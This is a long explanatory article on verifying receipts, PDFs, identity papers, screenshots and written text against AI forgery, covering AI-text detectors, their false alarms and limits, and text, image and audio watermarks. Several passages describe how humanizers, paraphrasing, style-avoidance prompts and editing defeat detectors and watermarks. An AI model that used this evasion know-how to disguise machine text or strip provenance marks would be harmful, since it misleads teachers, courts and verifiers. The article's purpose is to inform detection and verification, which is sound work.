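| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 9 |
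| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 7 |
| People, from their ratings | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' success mainly to checking arithmetic. Claude reported a wrong sum in 97.2% of the generated receipts, and Gemini in 85.9%. These percentages come from the models' own assessments, not an independent count. GPT-4o's image generator draws digits that look right without calculating them.

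The comparison is also unfair to people because the researchers asked them only about appearance. Someone with a calculator could find the same mistakes in about a minute.

Here is how the check works on an invented receipt from a café where the sales tax is 8.25%.

| Line | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees at $3.50 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Sandwich | $8.25 | |
| Soup | $6.40 | |
| Cake | $4.10 | |
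| Subtotal | $26.25 | $25.75 |
| Tax at 8.25% | $1.98 | $2.12 |
| Total | $28.23 | $27.87 |

The printed subtotal and tax add up to the printed total, so the bottom of the receipt looks correct at a glance. But the four item lines add up to $25.75, not the printed subtotal of $26.25. The printed tax of $1.98 doesn't match either figure, since a rate of 8.25% gives $2.12 on $25.75 and $2.17 on $26.25. It would be right for a subtotal of $24.00, which doesn't appear on the receipt.

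Before accusing anyone, the verifier should look for an innocent explanation. An unlisted 50-cent charge would explain the subtotal. Some food may be exempt from tax, but the exempt food would have to total $2.25, and no item or combination of items here does. Two unexplained errors justify a call to the café but don't prove forgery, because tills have faults and people misread faded print.

It is unclear whether newer generators still make such errors. All the fakes in *GPT4o-Receipt* came from one pair of models, and Zhang and colleagues expect the errors to become a less reliable clue as generators improve. A forger can already avoid them by calculating the figures in a spreadsheet and discarding any image that misprints one.

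To estimate what would happen if forgers got the sums right, the researchers counted a receipt as caught only if the model had also flagged its appearance or facts. Claude's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. The real drop may be larger, because a model that detects a wrong sum may also rate the rest of the receipt more harshly. A wrong sum is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a correct one is only weak evidence that a receipt is genuine.

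### Five checks, from the sums to the issuer

The checks below start with the cheapest. When a lot depends on the document, it makes sense to go straight to the last.

**Arithmetic, dates and reference numbers.** A verifier can add up the figures and check that an invoice is dated after the supplier began trading, that a weekday matches its date, and that an account number is the same throughout. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experienced staff do this. The researchers, who include Scam.ai employees, had AI agents edit 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The agents replaced the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, and left every amount and date unchanged. Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's files without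 knowing they had been altered.

Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements mentioned a real sign of forgery, and all 14 concerned mismatched numbers. Reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 cases where an account number was inconsistent within one file, but only 5 of the 78 where it was inconsistent only between files. Software can make these comparisons consistently, though it has to allow for applicants who have two accounts or have moved house. The study had only three reviewers and no genuine files, so it can't show how often such staff would reject honest applicants.

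**Fonts and layout.** These should be compared with a document known to come from the same issuer in the same period, not with memory. Ren's reviewers thought the transactions on some savings statements looked cropped and the backgrounds inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. Tan and colleagues' participants made the same mistake when they rejected about half of the genuine receipts. Even a perfect match is weak evidence of authenticity if the forger started from a real document.

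A PDF records which program made it, which fonts it contains and sometimes its earlier versions, because some editors append changes to the file without deleting the earlier content. A scan or screenshot of the PDF contains none of this information. In Ren's study, the original holder's name was still in the bookmarks of some payslips, and no reviewer mentioned it.

These details mean little unless the verifier knows what is normal for the issuer. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking French sick-leave certificates. It learns the program names, fonts, number of revisions and type of QR code found in an issuer's genuine files, then flags any file that differs. In a test on files from two imitation issuers, it flagged all 300 forgeries made with ordinary editors, including some with the original metadata restored,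 and none of the 60 genuine certificates. When the same software used general rules instead, it gave every file the same score, genuine or forged. For example, the general rules treated a second revision as suspicious, although one issuer normally added one when it signed a certificate.

The tool accepted as genuine all 60 forgeries where the forger had reused a font already on the page and restored the metadata. Its perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because it gave the same verdict on every certificate forged in the same way. If an issuer updated its software, the tool would raise false alarms until someone updated the reference files.

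Some issuers add digital signatures to their PDFs. The issuer's software calculates a hash of the file and signs that hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signed data has not changed. The verifier must also check that the key belongs to the issuer, since forgers can sign files with their own keys. El Jakani and colleagues also cite research showing that attackers can change what a reader sees in a signed PDF without invalidating the signature, for example by hiding content in the file before it is signed. A valid signature from the right issuer, checked in up-to-date software, is strong evidence, but most certificates are not digitally signed, and printing a signed file removes the signature.

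A verifier can check a document with its issuer. A shop can look up a receipt number in its till records, and an employer can confirm a salary. The verifier should find the issuer's contact details independently of the document. In some of El Jakani's forgeries, the QR code for verifying the certificate led to a different website, so a careless checker who scanned it could have received a false confirmation from the forger.

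The verifier should ask the issuer for the date, amount and payee on record, because asking only whether invoice 4417 exists won't expose a forger who has changed the amount on a genuine invoice. Issuers can also put a hidden mark on documents in advance to help software detect changes. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a test on 100 pages from *AIForge-Doc* in which software used such a mark to locate the altered field very accurately.

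The issuer's reply can be much stronger evidence than a detector's score. If a supplier failed to find 1% of its genuine invoices and wrongly confirmed 1% of forged ones, the reply "we have no such invoice" would be 99 times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine invoice. If 1 invoice in 100 were forged, that reply would raise the chance of forgery to 50%, compared with about 3% for a TruFor flag. The supplier's error rates are assumptions, and a careless office would do worse, but better image generators would not change them.

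### Identity papers

Identity cards and passports rely on physical features such as fine-line printing, holograms and chips. When a customer proves their identity by uploading a photograph of the document, the bank has little chance to check these. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available image generators and concluded that they imitate the surface appearance of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features.

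Checking a card's design is less reassuring when a forger edits a picture of a genuine card, because the design is already right. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, recent AI tools can match the font, spacing and background of the field they replace, and high-quality reprinting and lamination can suppress some of the remaining traces. Forgers can also blend two faces into one portrait that resembles both people, so either person may pass when their face is compared with the photograph.

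The machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport's photo page include check digits, which anyone can calculate by multiplying the characters of a field by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adding the results and keeping the last digit. A birth date of 14 February 1990 appears as 900214, which gives 63 + 0 + 0 + 14 + 3 + 4 = 84, so the check digit is 4. If a forger changes the year to 1980, the digit should become 7. This catches forgers who forget to update the digit, but the formula is public, so a careful forger will get it right.

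The chip in a modern passport is much stronger evidence, because the issuing state has digitally signed the data on it. A verifier with the passport in hand can read the chip and compare its portrait with the printed one and the holder. A verifier who has only a photograph of the passport can ask the holder to scan the chip with a phone, or check the details through a government service where one is available.

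### Screenshots of messages and emails

A screenshot may be a genuine record of a screen that displayed something false. Someone can edit a web page in their own browser, or type invented messages into an app that imitates a chat, and then capture the result. An examiner would find no signs of alteration, because nobody altered the image. An even simpler trick is to save a friend's number under another person's name and have the friend send the messages. The screenshot then shows real messages in a real app under a false name.

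Image generators can also be used to forge documents and screenshots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* shows fake flight cancellations and bank transfers made with GPT-4o. There is little evidence on how well people or software detect such images. Fu and colleagues left screenshots for future work, but the near-chance results on edited computer files suggest that detectors would struggle.

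A verifier can still compare a screenshot with the real app. In *TextFake* (2026), a test of detectors on images full of text, researchers told multimodal models to check whether the interface, borders and lettering matched the genuine platform. Someone checking by hand can take a screenshot on the same type of phone and compare the time format, spacing and order of the messages. Differences may come from another app version or language setting, and a screenshot of a real page edited in the browser will match the genuine design.

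Asking to see the conversation itself is usually more productive than examining a screenshot of it. The person who took the screenshot can open the conversation on their phone while the verifier scrolls through earlier messages and checks the number behind the contact name. The other person's phone provides a separate copy. The company that runs the app may not be able to help, because services with end-to-end encryption generally don't keep readable messages; only the participants can decode them.

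Emails are easier to check than chats if the recipient still has the original message. Its headers list the servers it passed through, and many mail providers add a DKIM signature that covers the text and the sender's address. A valid signature shows that a server authorised by the sender's domain handled the message and that the signed parts have not changed since, but it doesn't show who wrote the message. A screenshot or forwarded copy normally lacks this evidence, so the verifier needs the message file from the mailbox.

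### When no issuer can answer

Some documents can't be checked with the issuer. A market stall may keep no copy of a handwritten receipt, and a company may have closed or deleted its old records. Banks generally won't discuss an account without the customer's consent or a legal order. The verifier can then look for someone else's record of the same event, such as a card payment, a delivery log or a tax return. A cash purchase may leave no record except a handwritten receipt, and it may then be impossible to tell whether the receipt is genuine.

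The issuer may also be part of the fraud. A supplier who has agreed to bill for work that nobody did will confirm the invoice, and a relative's company will confirm a payslip for a job that doesn't exist. Because these documents are not forged, every check on the file will pass. The verifier needs evidence from a source with no stake in the claim, such as the bank's payment records or a site visit to see whether the work was done.

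## Checking written text

Plain text gives an inspector very little to examine, because copying a message out of its original app or file leaves only the words. A dispute over a text may be about who wrote it, whether a machine did, or whether it is true, and answering one of these questions rarely answers the others.

Suppose a builder produces an email in which a customer agrees to pay £3,000 for extra work, and the customer denies sending it. Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the email wouldn't show whether it is genuine, because the builder could have typed a fake in a minute without AI, and the customer could have had a chatbot draft a real one. The original message, with its headers, would be much better evidence.

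Whether a machine wrote a text matters directly when the claim is about who wrote it. A teacher may want to know whether a student wrote an essay, and a court may want to know whether a witness statement is in the witness's own words.

### Why some readers can tell and most can't

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) measured judgements of authorship and truth separately. On the study's website, JudgeGPT, 1,054 people rated fragments of news on two scales, one for whether a person or a machine wrote them and one for whether they were legitimate or fake. Six language models wrote the machine-made fragments. Participants gave human and machine text almost the same authorship ratings, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Their legitimacy ratings for human and machine text also overlapped almost completely.

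This result agrees with the near-chance results for text in the studies that covered several media, but it is weaker evidence than expected from the number of participants. About 98% of the fragments were machine-made. If the 2,318 judgements split the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing, and the study could have missed a real difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation. The published counts also conflict, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would have made at least 5,270 judgements, not 2,318.

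*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that some readers could identify AI-generated text very well. The researchers paid nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, label each as human or AI-generated, and explain each label in a paragraph. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one from a publication such as the *New York Times* or *Scientific American*.

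The four freelancers who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The five who often used them for writing or editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. These five were therefore about 23 times as likely to flag an AI article as a human one, compared with 1.1 times for the other four.

Both groups read the same 60 articles, so differences in the material can't explain the gap. Experience with AI writing probably explains it, though the frequent users may also have already been better editors. JudgeGPT's participants resembled Russell's first group, since they were mostly ordinary readers rating short fragments with sliders. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough, because Cooke's participants who were familiar with synthetic media did no better than the others.

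The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, including words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed lists that always had three items, quotations in which every expert sounded alike, and invented people named Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

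Experienced readers can still fail badly when a model's writing style changes. One of the five readers caught at least 86.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro. This reader took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. When Russell and colleagues prompted o1-pro to avoid the habits the readers had listed, the same reader caught none of its articles. A majority vote of the five was still wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, because the readers relied on different clues. As with doubtful recordings, several separate judgements are safer than one.

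### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives each token, which is a word or part of a word, a probability based on the words before it. After "thank you for your", "patience" is much more likely than "ladder". Chatbots build text largely from likely tokens, so their writing tends to be more predictable than a person's. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) found that the early model GPT-2 gave tokens a typical probability of about 3% in human passages of 200 tokens and about 5% in machine-written ones.

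Several detectors look for machine-written text by measuring how predictable a passage is to a language model. GPTZero, a commercial service, also measures burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies through a text. The open-source detector Binoculars compares how predictable the passage is under two related models. DetectGPT makes small changes to the wording and checks whether the passage becomes less probable, as machine-written text usually does.

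Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, as most image detectors are. One is Pangram, a commercial service whose developers repeatedly retrain it on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI writing.

All of these detectors produce a score without evidence that a reader can check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that plagiarism software, by contrast, can show the matching source. A student accused of using AI therefore has no source to compare with their own work and can only dispute the score.

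### What commercial detectors catch

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, some from a plain request and others from a request to imitate one of the human writers, given five samples of that person's work.

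| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

These results are much better than those for most image or video detectors. A detector that raised no false alarms on 495 passages could still wrongly flag about 0.6% of human writing, but even then a flag would be strong evidence of machine authorship. Imitation of a particular person's writing is harder to catch, and it is what a forger would want when writing a letter in someone else's name. Five samples of a person's writing are easy to get from old emails or a blog.

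In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested the same three services on 1,992 human passages and AI versions of them. With each detector's cut-off set at the midpoint of its scale, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%.

They also measured how many AI passages each detector would miss if its false-alarm rate had to be at most 0.5%. Pangram missed no more than 0.35% of them, but GPTZero missed them all. GPTZero seems to have given its highest score to 0.7% of the human passages, so any cut-off that cleared those passages would flag nothing. A buyer who needs very few false alarms should therefore check whether a detector's scores allow a cut-off that strict.

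GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for the "AI" label, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI. Treating every result other than "human" as proof of AI writing is therefore much less reliable than the rates for the "AI" label suggest.

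Two good detectors can also label the same article differently. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The detectors' labels differed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero human. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

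### Rewriting and light editing

A forger can put AI text through a paraphraser or a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to avoid detection. Russell and colleagues ran detectors on the same articles that their experienced readers judged. The table gives the percentage of AI articles caught, with 30 articles in each column. For the last column, the researchers prompted the generator to avoid patterns typical of AI writing.

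| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding AI habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |

General AI models could not replace the readers. Even with a guide to the clues the readers used, GPT-4o detected only 3.3% of the articles in the last column.

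Jabarian and Imas found a similar order when they rewrote all their AI passages with the humanizer StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any combination of genre and generator. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

Pangram's advantage doesn't hold against every humanizer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's average scores fell close to zero after another humanizer, Undetectable AI, rewrote the text. Pangram and GPTZero agreed moderately well before the rewriting but only weakly afterwards. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a text was written without AI if its author had a reason to hide using it.

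Honest writers also mix their own words with a machine's. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, tested the detector Pangram on ten extracts from papers published before ChatGPT, because one part of the conference had banned AI writing except for copy-editing. Pangram flagged none of the extracts after GPT-5.5 had corrected or lightly polished them, and none in which the model had written 20% or less of the text. It did flag AI passages that a person had lightly edited. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that changing a few words doesn't disguise AI text, and that a short AI passage in a human text can go unnoticed.

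If someone uses a chatbot to add one false paragraph to a genuine ten-page report, a detector that scores large blocks of text may pass the whole document. Audio detectors can make the same mistake when only a few words of a recording are synthetic.

### False alarms on particular writers

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors from 2023. On average, they flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native speakers used a smaller range of words, which made their essays more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

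Results currently vary with the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a higher AI score and others a lower one, though the author and content were the same. Janga and Zhan report that the detectors' false-alarm rates on human text in that study ranged from 0% to 100%.

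*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a test of Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. The test took place after a writer argued that detectors penalise the careful English taught in African schools. Pangram flagged none of the articles. That is reassuring, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, and it would be higher for new articles if Pangram's developers had used these ones in training.

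Even a detector with very few false alarms will sometimes be wrong about a particular person. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes testing an essay of about 5,000 words that he wrote without AI. The detector Pangram labelled the whole essay entirely human, but labelled one section of about 300 words, tested on its own, entirely AI-written with high confidence. When he split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled all the pieces human. An accuser who tests many extracts and reports only the worst one can therefore produce a false alarm much more easily than the published rates suggest.

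### Why short passages are hard

A detector based on predictability averages a weak signal over many tokens. In a short passage, one unusual name or a stock phrase can change the average a great deal, so human and machine scores overlap more. This also upsets the cut-off. Janga and Zhan show that if the average human score stays the same at every length, a cut-off set on passages of n₀ tokens gives this false-alarm rate on passages of n tokens:

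false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here z is the cut-off's distance above the average human score, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, z is 2.326. If someone set that cut-off on 200-token passages and then used it on 50-token ones, the distance would be multiplied by √(50 ÷ 200) = 0.5, giving 1.163, and the false-alarm rate would rise to 12.2%.

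They checked this with Binoculars on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The second column of the table shows the results when they set a cut-off for 5% false alarms on 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and used it at every length. The last two columns show the results when they set a new cut-off for each length to keep false alarms at about 5%.

| Length in tokens | False alarms with the 200-token cut-off | AI passages caught with a cut-off for that length | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
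|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 11.8 |

A simpler detector, which used only GPT-2's average probabilities, failed in the opposite way. Human text looks less predictable when the model has few earlier words to go on, so at 10 tokens the 200-token cut-off gave only 1.0% false alarms, and the detector missed nearly all of the AI passages. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text with 5% false alarms. They recommend that a detector return "not enough text" instead of a verdict when a passage is too short for it to catch a useful share of AI text.

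Trained classifiers do better on short text, but how much better is uncertain. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram missed about 1.7% of AI text and GPTZero about 9.5%, calculated from the rates Jabarian and Imas give for each genre and generator. The AI passages were often noticeably more formal than the casual human reviews and blog posts they were meant to match, which may have made them easier to detect. One AI passage printed as an example is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke, which is easy to tell apart from a blog post.

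Jabarian and Imas's choice of cut-offs probably helped their results as well. For short reviews, they used the cut-offs that worked best on the passages they were testing, and Pangram's were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. NeurIPS used Pangram's usual cut-off of 0.75 on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT. Pangram flagged every block of 250 to 350 words, 91% of the blocks of about 100 words, and 62% of those of about 50 words. A buyer who can't tune the cut-off on similar text should expect something closer to the NeurIPS results.

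### A limit on any detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any possible detector can perform, so better software can't always solve the problem. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any collection of texts, such as all those containing the word "delve", there is some chance that a machine's text falls in it and some chance that a person's does. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all possible collections. It is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

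A detector's flagged texts are one such collection, so its catch rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with 5% false alarms can catch at most 25% of machine text. Applying this at every cut-off and adding up the area under the curve gives the limit on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0.9, it is 0.995.

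The theorem doesn't give a value of TV for real text, but detector tests can help estimate it, because TV must be at least as large as the gap between a detector's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. Pangram's results in the Epoch AI test suggest that TV is close to 1 for 500-word passages generated from a plain request, so the limit hardly matters there. It matters more for imitations, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that the comparison can be between one person's writing and the output of a model trained to mimic it. It matters most for very short messages, because people and chatbots both write things like "Yes, that's fine, thanks", which leaves no difference for a detector to find.

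Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a verifier may have many texts from the same source. A small difference that proves nothing in one text can become clear over a hundred, just as a slightly biased coin shows its bias after enough tosses. They calculated how many independent texts, n, are enough to raise the limit on the AUC to a chosen level:

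n ≥ (1 ÷ TV²) × ln(2 ÷ (1 − AUC))

When TV is 0.2, about 75 texts (25 × ln(20)) raise the limit on AUC from 0.68 to at least 0.90. Reaching 0.90 takes about 300 texts if TV is only 0.1.

A higher limit doesn't guarantee that a detector will reach it. The best detector generally reaches the underlying bound at only one cut-off, so its AUC can be lower than the limit, although Chakraborty and colleagues treat the two as equal. Their calculation still guarantees that the best possible detector would have an AUC of at least 0.78 with 75 texts, compared with at least 0.60 with one. Real detectors also improve with more text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

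The texts must come from the same source and be independent of each other. An investigator looking at a suspected bot account or a seller's 300 product reviews may have such a collection. Paragraphs from a single report work less well because they share a subject and style, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent texts require a larger sample. Pooling can also hide a forgery. If a forger added one email to 74 genuine ones, scoring all 75 together would mostly measure the genuine ones.

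### One short message or a long report

Suppose a tenant produces a message from the landlord that reads "Got the £900 in cash, thanks." The message is only about ten tokens long, so if a detector like Binoculars flagged it, a 1% chance that a machine wrote it would rise to about 2%. A forger wouldn't need a machine to write it either. The verifier should ignore the wording and, as with a screenshot, ask to see the original conversation, then check the landlord's bank deposits. Fifty other messages from the landlord would show how the landlord usually writes, but a forger who has seen them can copy the style.

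A good detector can often show that a machine wrote much of a long report, because there is enough text to analyze. That may still be poor evidence of fabrication, because many honest people use AI to write reports. Suppose 80% of fabricated inspection reports are AI-written, and so are 60% of genuine ones. Even a perfect detector would then flag fabricated reports only 1.3 times as often as genuine ones. If 1 report in 100 were fabricated, a flag would raise the chance that a report was fabricated from 1% to about 1.3%.

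A longer report helps the verifier mainly by providing more claims to check. An inspection report names a site, a date, an inspector and perhaps forty measurements, and each can conflict with another record. The verifier can also ask the inspector for the notes and photographs used to write the report.

If the dispute is about authorship, the verifier can ask for earlier drafts. When NeurIPS had doubts about 123 papers, it gave their authors a chance to avoid rejection by supplying an online version history that showed their work before and after they used AI. Such a history could be faked, but that would take much longer than generating the paper. Someone who wrote a text alone may have no drafts to show, so missing drafts are weak evidence of AI use.

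## Looking for a watermark

The traces that detectors rely on fade as generators improve, but developers add watermarks on purpose so that software with the right key can find them. A text watermark gets around part of the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, because it makes machine text measurably different to anyone with the key without readers noticing.

### Marks in pictures, sound and video

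An image watermark is a faint pattern of changes in brightness and colour, usually spread over the whole picture so that a cropped copy still contains part of it. Developers often train two networks together, one to add the pattern and one to read it. During training they compress, crop and resize the marked pictures, so the networks learn a pattern that survives these changes.

Some systems watermark a picture while generating it. Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. The Gaussian Shading method hides the watermark in that noise, while Stable Signature adjusts the part of the generator that draws the final pixels.

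In audio, the software adds a quiet signal where louder sound hides it. Some audio marks repeat many times a second, so a detector can identify which part of a recording is synthetic. This would help when a forger has replaced a single phrase. Video marks usually sit in individual frames, and the detector combines the evidence from many of them.

### Marks in word choice

Plain text has no pixels or sound to alter, so a watermark has to lie in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes one method. Before a model picks each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The favoured tokens, called the green list, make up a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ (gamma). The software then makes them slightly more likely to be picked. Someone with the key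 can later recreate each division and count the favoured tokens in a text.

The watermarking method used in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, does not change the probability of each word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would work equally well. A model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. The watermarking software instead calculates that number from the key and the few preceding words, so the choice still looks random to anyone without the key. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

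### How long a text has to be

The green-list test compares the number of favoured tokens with the number expected by chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of favoured ones, and z is how many standard deviations G lies above the expected count. If γ is 0.5, an unmarked text should contain about as many favoured tokens as unfavoured ones. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, the excess is 30, the standard deviation is √50 (about 7.1), and z is about 4.2. If 13 of 20 are favoured, the share is still 65%, but the excess is 3, the standard deviation is about 2.2, and z is about 1.3.

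The last column of the table shows how often a text without a watermark would score at least as high by chance, if each token were equally likely to be favoured or not.

| Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 4% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

For a given share of favoured tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double z. A stronger push towards favoured tokens would shorten the text needed to detect the watermark. In one example in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a passage expected to contain 9 favoured tokens by chance contained 28. But a strong push also makes the model use words it otherwise wouldn't have, which can make the writing worse.

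The chances in the table are too optimistic for real text because the results for each token aren't independent, as coin tosses are. A common phrase produces the same pair of tokens, and so the same result, each time it appears. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) tested passages of 200 tokens with γ at 0.5 and found that the z-test's false-alarm rate was consistently higher than the formula predicts. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) also found that z-scores for unmarked text don't follow the standard bell curve. A court or employer should therefore ask for a false-alarm rate measured on genuine documents like the one in dispute.

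OpenAI has published results for its text watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a target of 1% false alarms. If the square-root rule held for textGrain, the detector would find the mark in about 23% of 50-token passages and 9% of 20-token ones. These estimates are rough, since the rule predicts 98% at 400 tokens rather than the reported 95%.

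### Why a receipt can hardly carry a mark

A watermark based on word choice can only be added where several words would do. Anthropic gives the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia* as an example of text without a choice, because the next word has to be "Mathematica". OpenAI's detector did substantially worse on mathematics than on psychology for the same reason.

Receipts and forms are short and consist mostly of fixed words and numbers. Suppose a receipt has 60 tokens, 50 of them fixed by the shop's name, the date, the items and the prices. If half of those 50 are favoured by chance, and the generator picks a favoured token for all ten free places, the count is 35 of 60. That gives a z of only 1.3, the same as for the 20-token message. A watermark would be even harder to detect in the landlord's message, "Got the £900 in cash, thanks".

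A receipt may still carry a watermark if an image generator drew the whole page, because the pattern is then in the pixels. The watermark would be much harder to find if the forger used AI to redraw only the total and pasted it into a photograph of a real receipt, as in the *AIForge-Doc* tests. A forger who types a false invoice in a word processor leaves no watermark.

### Ordinary handling

A text watermark survives copying and pasting, because the words stay the same, but editing damages it. In the green-list method, each division of the vocabulary depends on the preceding token, so changing one word upsets the check on that word and the next. If someone changes a random quarter of the tokens, about 56% of neighbouring pairs stay intact. In the 200-token example, the expected number of favoured tokens then falls from 130 to about 117, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.4. The text would need about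 560 tokens to bring z back up to 4. Rijo reports a similar weakness in textGrain, where detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

A watermark can survive more rewriting in a longer text, because paraphrases tend to keep some of the original phrases. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that the watermark in text people had thoroughly paraphrased became detectable after 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but few disputed emails are that long.

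Image watermarks survive everyday handling better. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added Google's SynthID to its pictures because a watermark can be more durable than the signed record attached to a file, which is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, resizes the picture or changes its format. OpenAI gives no survival rates, though, and people now routinely edit pictures with AI tools. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) reviews evidence that such editing can severely weaken image watermarks even though the picture still looks right. Someone who uses an AI app to brighten a sky may therefore remove a watermark accidentally.

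The evidence on audio watermarks is less encouraging. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine schemes against a wide range of distortions, and none withstood them all. Neural compression is a particular worry because it may discard a watermark that listeners can't hear.

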